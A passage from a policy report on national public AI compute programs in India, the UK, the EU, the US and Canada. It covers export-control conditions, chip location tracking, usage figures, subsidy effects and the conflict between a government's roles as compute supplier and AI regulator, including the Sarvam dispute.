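In return, the center describes its security, customers and supply chain to the US government, and agrees to inspections and reports. American officials can bar particular people from the site. The host government also has to assure the US that the technology will be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

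This examination is more thorough than any that the five national programs appear to give their operators. But the scheme has had little time to work, because the Diffusion Rule replaced it with two new types of approval three months later. BIS then abandoned that rule, so the 2024 version presumably stands again, but BIS doesn't appear to have named any data center that holds the status.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

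The UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated their terms directly. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, after G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The two companies also gave the US and UAE governments security assurances. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would largely operate. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centers in the US at least as large as those in the UAE.

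In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 is at least twice as fast as an H100, so a full purchase by either company would come close to a fully built Gigafactory in computing power. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish them, so outsiders can't judge whether the reports cover individual customers or only the location of the chips.

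The UAE soon got easier terms. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that on 10 July 2026 the US dropped the license requirement for the Emirati government and for approved companies, including G42 and the American firms operating in the UAE. The Commerce Department pointed to the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the US, so much of the official case was unrelated to how well Emirati data centers screen their customers. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argued in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it was unclear what the US had received in return.

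The American AI Exports Program attaches conditions to the sale of American AI technology. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department began setting it up that October. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and security measures for particular countries, and the government can support them with loans and diplomacy. The companies have to explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and their packages have to comply with American export controls. A government that bought a package for a national program would probably get an American operator along with the chips.

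### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would also require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for checking whether smugglers have moved them. Exporters might use inspections, signed statements from companies or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

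The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel about 200 kilometers a millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but only a stolen key can make it seem closer. Using several servers in different cities narrows down the location.

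In *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined the options and preferred signals, backed by physical inspections when a result looked suspicious. They thought the cost would be significant but manageable, and warned that the method has serious shortcomings and would mainly generate leads and make smuggling more expensive.

Industry has doubted that the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. However, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

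The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which the owner might anticipate. The criticism is fair, given the dummy servers alleged in the New York smuggling case. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, but Congress has not yet passed it.

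Location checks would be more useful for IndiaAI, which uses many private clouds, than for a single center such as Isambard-AI. They wouldn't show who was using a chip or for what.

Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. A country that fell out with Washington could then lose the use of chips it already owned, not only its future supply. Governments that fund these programs to gain independence would probably object strongly.

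### Who feels the conditions

American export controls reach Isambard's users through contracts. The University of Bristol has to consider the controls when it runs the machine, and its access terms pass this duty on to each user's institution. The terms warn that compliance is especially important when someone logs in from outside the UK. If a user breaks the law and a third party sues the university, the user's institution has to cover the cost. A researcher in Leeds can therefore cause her employer legal trouble by sharing an account with a colleague abroad whom the controls bar from access.

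In India the duties stop with the cloud companies, which buy the chips and so have to follow the American rules. IndiaAI only pays for some of the GPU hours. A startup on the portal might encounter the American rules as a clause in its cloud contract, or not at all. The cloud company has to check whether large customers have Chinese parent companies. IndiaAI's eligibility tests don't cover who owns an applicant, so each could assume that the other had checked.

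Canada's fund is even further removed, because ISED has no contract with the cloud company. The EU's Gigafactories would resemble Isambard when the consortium sells computing time itself. If a large American cloud company is the anchor customer, it would apply American rules to its own users on the site, and EuroHPC JU might never see the results.

### Paying for independence

Governments often fund these programs to depend less on foreign suppliers. Canada calls its plan a sovereign compute strategy, and the British government has a Sovereign AI unit. The EU's Gigafactory rules require EU control of the sites and exclude high-risk vendors, a label that European governments have mostly applied to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

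These goals conflict. Excluding Chinese vendors makes the EU more dependent on American chips, because no European company makes a comparable product in large quantities. EU control of a site determines who can sell it or shut it down, but doesn't change the export law that applies to the hardware inside.

Countries can't easily avoid these conditions by buying from China either. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

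Buying from Chinese suppliers may soon come with conditions too. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A public center could need Beijing's approval to install a restricted Chinese model on its own machines. Using the same model over the internet wouldn't count as an export. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

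The draft would have little effect on most current users because it exempts technology that is already public. The hospital-notes company, for example, could keep fine-tuning an open Chinese model. The draft would pose a greater risk to programs planning to build a large cluster with Chinese help.

### Outside scrutiny or lost customers

Supporters of conditions can argue that a foreign supplier will ask questions that a program's own government would rather avoid. A minister who wants the program's GPUs heavily used has little reason to investigate a popular cloud company, while an American export official doesn't care about India's take-up figures. The G42 case supports this view, since the company removed Huawei equipment under American pressure when its own government had not made it do so.

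American officials are mostly concerned with China, so they ask where chips are and whether a customer has a Chinese parent company. Their rules do not currently require data centers to report the size of training runs, and an Indian or British user with no foreign ties would attract little attention unless the work involved weapons or another banned use. Data centers send the information they do report to Washington, which has no obligation to share it with the program body or the country's own AI regulator.

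Opponents of strict conditions say they push buyers toward suppliers that impose fewer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, accepts that broad limits increase demand for Chinese chips. It argues that location checks would let the US approve more exports without losing track of the chips.

So far, few governments have switched to Chinese chips, probably because Nvidia's are better and Huawei can't make enough even for Chinese customers. The risk that they will switch is greater over a decade. After the Cray dispute, India built its own supercomputers, and American restrictions gave Chinese designers a guaranteed market. If Chinese chips become competitive and plentiful, a program that dislikes American questions will be able to buy them instead, although China's draft controls suggest that it would face questions there too.

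Unpredictable rules may do as much damage as strict ones. A Malaysian data center faced a planned national cap in January 2025, no cap in May and a license requirement in November 2026, while Emirati buyers went from a planned cap to license-free imports. These changes give governments a reason to look for other suppliers, even if they don't object to screening their users.

A program body can make better use of the conditions while they last. IndiaAI could ask its approved cloud companies for copies of any ownership checks and location reports they prepare for American officials, which would take the companies almost no extra work. If IndiaAI also required the checks and reports in its own contracts, they would continue even if the United States stopped requiring them.

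## How much AI development passes through these programs

The checks described so far apply only to people who use a national program. These programs probably supply less than 1% of the world's AI compute, and the companies that train the strongest models get theirs elsewhere. The records can still help a regulator, but how much they add depends on where the users would have gotten compute without the subsidy.

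### The programs beside private data centers

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes months, so probably only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to the headline of a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, the total sold would reach about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026.

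| | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2026 | About 50 million | Projected from Epoch AI's figures |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | In operation |
| Stargate Abilene, a single OpenAI site in Texas, November 2026 | 1.0 million | In operation |
| All seven EU Gigafactories | At least 600,000 | Planned |
| IndiaAI | About 38,000, if each GPU counts as one H100 | Under contract |
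| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | Installed |

The OpenAI estimate is the midpoint of a wide range in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the Abilene figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do as much computation in about 27 hours as Isambard-AI can do in a year.

These comparisons are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the unit reflects a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so it ignores differences in memory and networking. IndiaAI's stock is especially hard to convert, because it mixes small chips suited to running models with chips more than twice as fast as an H100.

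Adding up the programs' GPUs takes some guesswork. The UK has about 6,400 in its two machines. The EU's most powerful AI Factory has perhaps 25,000, since EuroHPC JU says a Gigafactory would have at least three to four times as many. Canada's awards so far total C$118 million. If companies pay a third to a half of each bill themselves, the awards and the companies' share together would keep 7,000 to 9,000 GPUs running for a year at C$3 an hour. With IndiaAI's 38,000, the total is close to 80,000. Doubling that to allow for the EU's other machines and the American program gives 160,000, or about 0.3% of 50 million.

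This share has probably been falling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and academia held a shrinking share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity as companies built faster. The Gigafactories may only slow the decline. If the world stock only doubled each year after 2026, it would reach 200 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028, and 600,000 of them would again be 0.3%.

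Outsiders know little about the rest. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to find data centers, and it estimates that those in its public database hold 46% of deployed AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. It can estimate each site's size and often name its main user, but it can't see individual jobs.

### Announced, installed and in use

Governments usually announce capacity, but a regulator learns about AI development only from the GPUs people use, because idle ones generate no project records. India has published or leaked enough figures to show how much announced capacity and actual use can differ.

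| Stage in India | GPUs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 10,000 | March 2024 |
| Offered by cloud companies | 14,517 | March 2025 |
| Approved | About 34,000 | June 2025 |
| Installed | About 17,300 | June 2025 |
| Available through the portal, by the government's count | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Committed by cloud companies | 33,099 | Early 2026 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | Early 2026 |
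| In use | 7,418 | Early 2026 |

The figure of 14,517 comes from a 2025 government reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. In June 2025, Outlook Business reported that two of the ten companies chosen in the first round, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet deployed any GPUs. The two companies said their contracts gave them until August.

The last three figures come from a letter IndiaAI sent to its cloud companies. The Economic Times reported the letter, and the website veda.ng repeats the figures but warns that no official document has confirmed them. They imply that users were running 22% of the committed GPUs. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also puts the share at a fifth, and attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

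*Democratising Compute in India*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, gives a higher figure of 15,114 GPUs in use out of around 40,000, or 38%. The GPUs assigned in the letter make up the same share, so both sources are probably counting assigned chips.

Counts of users vary for similar reasons. The portal showed 197 end users in mid-2026, the government told Parliament in March that it had approved 190 projects, and a parliamentary annex from February lists 305 beneficiaries in categories that may overlap. All three counts are small. If 190 projects were using 7,418 GPUs, they averaged 39 each, but a single award the size of Sarvam's 4,096 would account for more than half of the GPUs.

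The other governments publish even less about use. A veda.ng comparison of the American, British, EU and Indian programs found that none reports GPU-hours delivered. Each publishes the number that suits its design. The UK gives chip counts and the EU gives the number of sites, while the American pilot listed 840 research projects and 85 classroom awards in August 2026. A project could use one GPU for a week or hundreds for months, so 840 projects can't be compared with 5,448 chips.

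Operators should be able to produce the missing figures easily from their job logs, and publishing totals by type of user would not reveal anyone's research. Program bodies may prefer to wait, since a figure like India's 22% invites criticism. According to the comparison, though, pilots need time to fill up, and some sensitive work will never appear in a public table.

### Who uses the programs and who doesn't

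Of India's 190 projects, 78 came from government bodies, 76 from startups and small businesses, and 36 from academics and students, according to figures that the Indian news agency IANS (2026) took from the minister's reply. Government bodies were the largest group, though the portal is often described as a service for startups.

Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, interviewed several people who work with Indian startups. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told her that more than 60% of startups asking for GPUs wanted them for inference, about a quarter for fine-tuning, and only a few for training large models. He also estimated that training still took around 80% of GPU-hours, which is possible if a handful of large training projects use most of the time. These are one consultant's estimates, but if they are close, officials could cover most of the compute by watching a few projects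 closely.

None of these lists includes the developers of the strongest models. Epoch AI's midpoint estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Google and Meta mostly own their chips. The World Bank's *Compute* lists OpenAI among the companies that buy chips outright, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

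No public program can currently supply AI companies as large as Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, for a reported sum of up to US$15 billion a year that also covers part of a second site. The deal covers about eight times as many chips as IndiaAI's entire catalog. Subsidies also have little appeal to a company that size, because even the largest Canadian award would cover very little of its computing bill.

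Still, less than half of the world's AI compute goes to those five. The rest serves smaller language model companies, people running open models, recommendation systems, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. Most users of public programs belong to this group, where outsiders know least about who is building what.

### What would have happened without the subsidy

A program's records give a regulator new information about a project only if the state couldn't have learned of it otherwise. Most of the 78 government projects in India don't meet that condition, since ministries can ask their own agencies what they are doing. For other users, whether the records add information depends on what the user would have done at full price.

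Some users of these programs would otherwise have rented the same GPUs commercially. When they move to a public program, the state can see a project that already existed. But if a startup moved from Amazon to Isambard-AI, Amazon would lose its view of the project. The record would pass from a private company to a public body, and the two together would know no more than before.

Canada's fund probably attracts many users of this kind. Applicants need revenue or investors and must submit a contract with a cloud provider, so most could have paid for some compute themselves. In India, Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research body at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that the subsidized price gave researchers a viable alternative to clouds that charge in dollars. This suggests some were already using those clouds, but he gave no numbers.

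ISED could estimate the share by comparing a company's cloud spending before and after its award. The financial statements in the company's application should help to show the earlier spending. If spending rose by about the value of the refund, the money paid for new work. If it stayed flat, the fund mainly covered bills the company was already paying.

Other users could not have trained their models without help. In those cases, the program creates both a new developer and a record of that developer. Academic groups in the American pilot are the most likely examples. Dileep Gupta, co-founder of the Indian technology company Appinventiv, estimated on LinkedIn that renting GPUs to train a model with 10 billion parameters costs about US$1.6 million to US$2.1 million, as Outlook Respawn reported. Few startups can spend that on one model.

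Sarvam is harder to classify because reports differ on how much of its compute the government pays for. The Economic Times reported a compute bill of 2.47 billion rupees (about US$25 million) for its 4,096 H100s, with a subsidy of 987 million rupees, or 40%, that the government may convert into a small stake in the company. The bill works out to 138 rupees per GPU-hour, close to the prices in IndiaAI's tender, so it is plausible. But Outlook Business cites a report that the government covers the full cost for startups building foundation models.

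The two main training runs needed roughly 660,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost only about US$1 million at 138 rupees an hour. Sarvam could probably have paid for that itself. Its other work on the models probably took far more compute, and if it had been paying alone, the company might have cut that work back or started from someone else's open model.

IndiaAI accepted only 12 of more than 500 proposals, and what the rejected applicants did next could settle much of the question of what its subsidy changed. If most of the startups that narrowly missed out trained similar models on commercial clouds anyway, the subsidy mainly changed where the work happened. If they gave up or fine-tuned open models instead, it created new developers. Researchers could check this using the companies' published models and a short survey. The comparison should include only applicants near the cutoff, because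 if IndiaAI picked the strongest applicants, differences between accepted and rejected companies would be weak evidence of the subsidy's effect.

Asking applicants what they would do without the subsidy is less reliable, because they know that most funders want to pay for work that wouldn't happen otherwise.

Finally, users with something to hide can avoid the program. The 4,000 GPU-hours in the hospital-notes example cost less than US$3,000 through IndiaAI's portal and perhaps US$6,000 more at commercial prices. Somebody planning to strip the safeguards from an open model would probably pay the difference to avoid a proposal, a government login and a final report. The program adds no oversight of these users, so records that show no misuse are weak evidence about misuse elsewhere in the country.

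Some people with a reason to avoid these programs still use them, such as the eight users ACCESS removed and the researchers caught mining cryptocurrency. People who don't think they are breaking a rule, or don't expect anyone to check, will apply like everyone else.

Nobody can count the people who never applied, but rule changes offer some evidence of how many people avoid the programs' checks. When ACCESS introduced new certifications for international users, some presumably let their accounts lapse instead of signing. Most of them probably had unrelated reasons, such as a finished project or a new job. Following up with a random sample would give a rough upper limit on how many left to avoid the certifications. Only cloud companies' customer records could show how many people go straight to commercial clouds, and most countries don't require anyone to collect those records for this purpose.

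Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2025. A regulator who wants a single measure of the programs' reach could use the share of these models that used subsidized compute. This would miss most academic work, which is smaller, and every project whose developer doesn't say where it trained.

### After the weights leave

Once a user downloads a trained model, the operator can no longer see what is done with it. On Isambard-AI, the last thing the University of Bristol might record is a large outgoing transfer. Later work on the model happens on other machines, and much of it needs only a few GPUs.

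The program would have a detailed record of the hospital-notes company's three weeks of fine-tuning, but the company would then serve clinics from a commercial cloud for years. If it later retrained the model on insurance claims to predict which patients cost too much, the program would have no record of it. Sarvam's models are even harder to follow because anyone can download them for free. Thousands of people could adapt them without telling Sarvam or IndiaAI.

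AI companies can use a lot of compute after training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the rest for research and training. A startup with a popular product could have a similar split, and a program that paid only for its training would miss about half of its compute use.

Programs that allow inference can provide records of a startup's computing use for longer. If Kate is right about what Indian startups want, many will run their products on IndiaAI's approved clouds, and the providers will have continuing records of how much inference each startup runs. Isambard bans commercial use, which may be a sensible policy for public money, but it means a startup has to leave the machine, and its record there ends, just as its model starts to affect the public.

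When a project ends, a program body could ask the user to submit the name of the released model and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights file. If an identical copy of the model later turned up in a crime, investigators could use the hash to match it to the project that trained it. This would cost almost nothing, but changing any of the weights changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy wouldn't match.

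### One portal or many clouds

Low use has led some critics to argue that India should give up the central portal. The Takshashila Institution proposes government vouchers that users could spend on any private or public cloud meeting common technical standards. A startup would get GPUs immediately through a cloud dashboard it already knows. In return, it would have to release the resulting models and datasets openly.

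Takshashila argues that the portal has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one. Users who get through the approval process then face fixed quotas and a limited choice of chips. Kate also raised with Singh the seven-day limit on leases, which puts fine-tuning jobs at risk. The hospital-notes company would have to renew twice to finish its three-week job. Vouchers would deal with the waiting and the quotas, but would do less for startups that can't afford their share of the bill, a problem that Telecom Live also identifies as a cause of low use.

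Vouchers would seem to make a regulator's job harder, because the program would no longer have project proposals to check jobs against. One project's records could also be spread across several clouds, possibly including American ones such as Amazon and Microsoft, as they are in the US program. The issuing body would still know who received a voucher and where they spent it, much like ISED in Canada.

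Common reporting standards could offset some of this loss. If every participating cloud had to report each voucher's GPU-hours, chip types and job sizes in the same format, the program body could add up a user's compute across all of them, and a developer would find it harder to split its work among providers unnoticed. Nothing IndiaAI publishes suggests it can add up usage this way now. Takshashila proposes shared standards so that users can move between clouds easily, and the reporting would be an additional requirement.

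The voucher program could keep a short version of the proposal that asks for the base model, the largest number of GPUs and the type of job. A user could complete it in ten minutes, and the program could verify the user's identity and check government lists before issuing the voucher. Large requests could still go to a committee. Small users would avoid most of the delay that Takshashila criticizes, and the program would still collect the information that an operator can check.

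The requirement to release everything openly is more doubtful. It would give the public a list of what the subsidy produced, which India lacks today. But open weights are the hardest to track after release, and the hospital-notes company could not safely publish a model that might reproduce patients' records. A biology group might also have good reasons to hold back its model. The program could instead require a public description of every model and decide case by case whether the weights should be released.

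Experts who want the portal reformed disagree about whom it should serve. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidized GPUs on a few strong players because scale matters so much for the most capable models. Subbarao preferred small, easy-to-get baseline allocations for researchers in areas such as safety and Indian languages, and more compute for startups that show results. Balaji's plan would produce a few large projects that officials could follow closely. Subbarao's would bring in many more developers, including some whom no regulator would otherwise notice, but officials would have less information about each one.

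## When the government is both supplier and regulator

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) pays for the IndiaAI portal's GPUs, will decide whom the portal should serve, and is drafting the country's AI rules. A ministry that both funds and regulates companies has a reason to go easy on them, because it shares the credit for their success. But it can also set conditions that a regulator would need a new law to impose, since anyone who refuses doesn't get the GPUs.

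### Who funds, allocates and regulates

| Job | India | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the compute | MeitY, with users paying part | DSIT, through UKRI | The EU budget and national governments | NSF, other agencies and company donations |
| Chooses users | IndiaAI, a division of MeitY | UKRI and DSIT | EuroHPC JU and host countries, each for its own share | Expert reviewers, in the pilot |
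| Regulates AI | MeitY drafts the rules | DSIT leads on policy; existing regulators enforce their own laws | The Commission, for general-purpose models | States, under their own laws; no single federal regulator |
| Controls exports | Commerce ministry | Department for Business and Trade | National governments, under a common EU regulation | Commerce Department |

All four governments assign export controls to a different body from the one that allocates GPUs. Apart from export controls, India has the greatest overlap between supplying GPUs and regulating AI. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes IndiaAI as a business division of MeitY whose aims include wider access to AI and its responsible use. In February 2026, a Press Information Bureau document presented the 38,000 subsidized GPUs and the government's non-binding AI guidelines together. IndiaAI's chief operating officer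 has also called for wider consultation on AI safety rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

Binding rules are taking longer. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in April that a new government group would press for a single legal framework. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, according to *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the paper was still late on 6 December and that the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models. That reason is plausible, and the delay doesn't show that the ministry is protecting anyone. In the meantime, IndiaAI's agreements with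 startups are one of the few ways the government can set terms for Indian model developers.

In the UK, DSIT helps choose projects for the AI Research Resource and leads AI policy. The UK has no general AI law, so existing bodies such as the data protection regulator handle enforcement. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and represents the EU on EuroHPC JU's governing board. The US separates supply from regulation the most, because NSF has no power over AI companies outside its own programs.

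### What gets counted

In August 2026 the Indian government reported that it had selected 20 foundation models for support and approved 237 computing projects, with 9.3 million GPU-hours and 15 cloud providers (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). It also counted 62 prototypes and 20 deployed products. An official who turned down a doubtful project or closed an account would have lowered some of these numbers and raised none. The ministry could easily change this by also publishing how many accounts it reviewed, how many it suspended and why.

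### The Sarvam dispute

In November 2026 Sarvam, the startup with IndiaAI's largest known award, began selling access to open models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) attributes the backlash to Sarvam's role as a leading advocate of Indian independence in AI. Critics asked whether a company with subsidized GPUs should build a business on foreign models.

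Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the company had used its subsidized GPUs to train Sarvam 105B from scratch and ran the new service on GPUs it had obtained privately. On 25 November S Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said the ministry saw no misuse, based on "what Sarvam has told us" and people's experience of the service, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He added that AI companies need revenue and that the ministry was still supporting Sarvam's work toward a trillion-parameter model.

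Krishnan may well be right, since Kumar's account is specific and nobody has produced evidence against it. But the ministry could have checked the operators' network logs, which would show whether any subsidized GPUs were serving customers. Krishnan may have seen them, but he cited only the company's account and users' experience. He is also closely involved in the coming rules. In July he said India needed safeguards that didn't "stifle innovation", according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

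The government also expects to own part of the company. In return for the subsidized GPUs, Sarvam issued it debentures, which are debt that must convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* puts the expected stake at 1–2% in a funding round that valued Sarvam at about US$1.5 billion, so it would be worth US$15–30 million. That amount is too small to sway a national government by itself. The government has more to lose politically, because a finding of misuse would embarrass the ministry that chose Sarvam.

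In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan agree that a company with public support must stay accountable for the technology it was supposed to develop. But they blame government policy more than Sarvam, arguing that India picked a few champions without building the industry around them. If they are right, the ministry has even more reason to be lenient, because it has few other companies to turn to.

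Dependence on suppliers can have the same effect. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, class both IndiaAI and the American pilot as outsourced provision, in which governments get AI resources from private firms. Outsourcing is quick, but they warn that it can leave a government reliant on those firms and less able to understand the technology for itself. An IndiaAI official who wanted to penalize a large cloud company would have to find somewhere else for its users to run their jobs.

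### Defense, state users and secrecy

When the UK government invited researchers to use Isambard-AI in June 2025, defense and national security was one of four priority areas. Applicants had a week to answer 17 questions, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. The published criteria were fit with the priorities, ambition, and experience with GPUs, and did not include the harm a project might do.

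A minister may therefore have asked for the kind of proposal that would worry a screener. If an unknown startup applied to train a model that guides drones toward moving targets, a reviewer would probably ask who was behind the company and who would use the model. A university group with the same plan could have submitted it to the defense call and gained credit for matching a priority.

Defense research gets less outside scrutiny, though it isn't misuse. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and Isambard's rule that users must share useful results is hard to follow in classified work. If officials waive that rule for a project, the public may never learn that the project existed.

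Civilian ministries are users too, and government bodies have had more IndiaAI projects than any other group. India's data protection law lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as national security. If an AI law did the same, the largest group of IndiaAI projects could face lighter rules than the rest. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik 2026) argues that India's law should hold the state to the same standard as business.

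### The argument for building standards in

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) makes the best-developed case for combining supply and oversight. The US government appointed 12 experts from universities, government and private organizations to plan a national AI resource. They saw a chance to "design in" standards for responsible research before the resource opened, instead of adding them after people had formed habits.

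Under their plan, staff and an ethics board would have developed criteria for judging proposals by their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Users would take regular training, and legally protected data would stay in a separate secure zone. From the start, the system would collect the figures that evaluators needed. The organization running the resource would have a process for reporting, judging and correcting violations of its ethics policies.

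The task force's plan had its own conflict of interest. The organization running the resource would choose the members of the ethics board, with input from federal officials, and the board would report to that organization's executives. To offset this, the task force proposed an outside evaluator and public annual reports. When NSF announced the new Operations Center, it mentioned neither an ethics board nor an outside evaluator, though the award's terms may include them.

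A funder can also act faster than a regulator. The Commerce Department's identity checks for foreign cloud customers have remained a proposal since 2024, while ACCESS announced NSF's ban on people tied to restricted organizations within a day. But a formal rulemaking would have given the retired and self-employed researchers whom ACCESS excluded a chance to object first.

India has such an opportunity now, while MeitY is supporting Sarvam's next model. Sarvam 105B activates about a tenth of its parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model did the same and trained on the same 12 trillion tokens, it would take roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 5 million GPU-hours on H100s. The figure would be lower if the model activated a much smaller share, as some models of that size do, and higher if it trained on more data. The run could come close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and India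 has no threshold of its own. MeitY could ask for a FLOP estimate, safety tests before release and reports of serious incidents as conditions of its support.

The government's leverage through subsidy conditions would be limited. The subsidy on Sarvam's first award was worth about US$10 million, and the company has since raised US$234 million from investors. If the conditions were expensive, Sarvam could pay full price for GPUs instead. A law would also cover companies that never ask for public GPUs.

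### The conditions programs attach

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and found in October 2024 that programs most often required open publication or particular licenses. Its comparison of six jurisdictions lists only one condition on the models themselves, a Chinese requirement to register large language models. It also lists India's ban on resale.

The terms for Isambard-AI go further in regulating the operator's conduct. The University of Bristol must tell UKRI within a month if it decides to open a formal misconduct investigation connected with the grant. It must have policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, and UKRI can ask about the grant's results for seven years after it ends. UKRI and the university share responsibility for making sure ethical issues reach the right regulator.

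The published grant terms don't require users to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to report harm it causes later. The other programs' published conditions mostly cover eligibility, money, security and final reports. A safety condition need not be a burden. The hospital-notes company, for example, could test whether its model repeats patients' records word for word, and promise to tell the program if the model ever leaked one.

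No program appears to have publicly penalized anyone over the safety of an AI model. Few programs set safety conditions, so users have had few to breach. Programs have punished users for other reasons. Besides the accounts closed at ACCESS, NSF suspended a researcher from federal funding over the 2014 cryptocurrency mining, after an investigation by its inspector general.

### Separating the jobs

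The usual remedy for a conflict like this is to split the agency. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The EU comes closest to this arrangement for AI. EuroHPC JU allocates computing time and the European Commission enforces the AI Act, although the Commission also has a say in allocation.

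Completely separating the supplier from the regulator would be expensive for a small program and would cut the regulator off from people who understand the machines. A cheaper option would leave allocation where it is and send allegations of misuse to someone with no stake in the program's success. NSF's inspector general played that role in the mining case. In India, an official from another ministry could have reviewed the complaint against Sarvam.

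### Registers and audits

A public register of allocations would let outsiders check what officials report. IndiaAI promises a monthly list of approved users, and the American pilot and EuroHPC JU publish lists of projects. Britain's freedom of information law covers both UKRI and the University of Bristol, so journalists can request records, though it has an exemption for national security.

India's figures show why a list of names isn't enough. Sarvam's award alone would supply 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the 9.3 million that the government reported for all 237 projects. Either the total leaves out the awards for building large models, or Sarvam received far less than the government announced. A register of the GPU-hours granted to and used by each project would show which explanation is correct.

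It should also record suspensions and the reasons for them. For defense projects, the program could publish only their number and total GPU-hours, and let an auditor with security clearance see the details. This would at least show how much of a public machine's time went to secret work.

Outside audits already cover spending. The European Court of Auditors examines EuroHPC JU's accounts each year, and UKRI can ask Bristol for an independently examined statement of its grant spending. But an accountant can confirm that a cloud company billed for 4,096 GPUs without learning whether the GPUs were used to train a model or serve customers.

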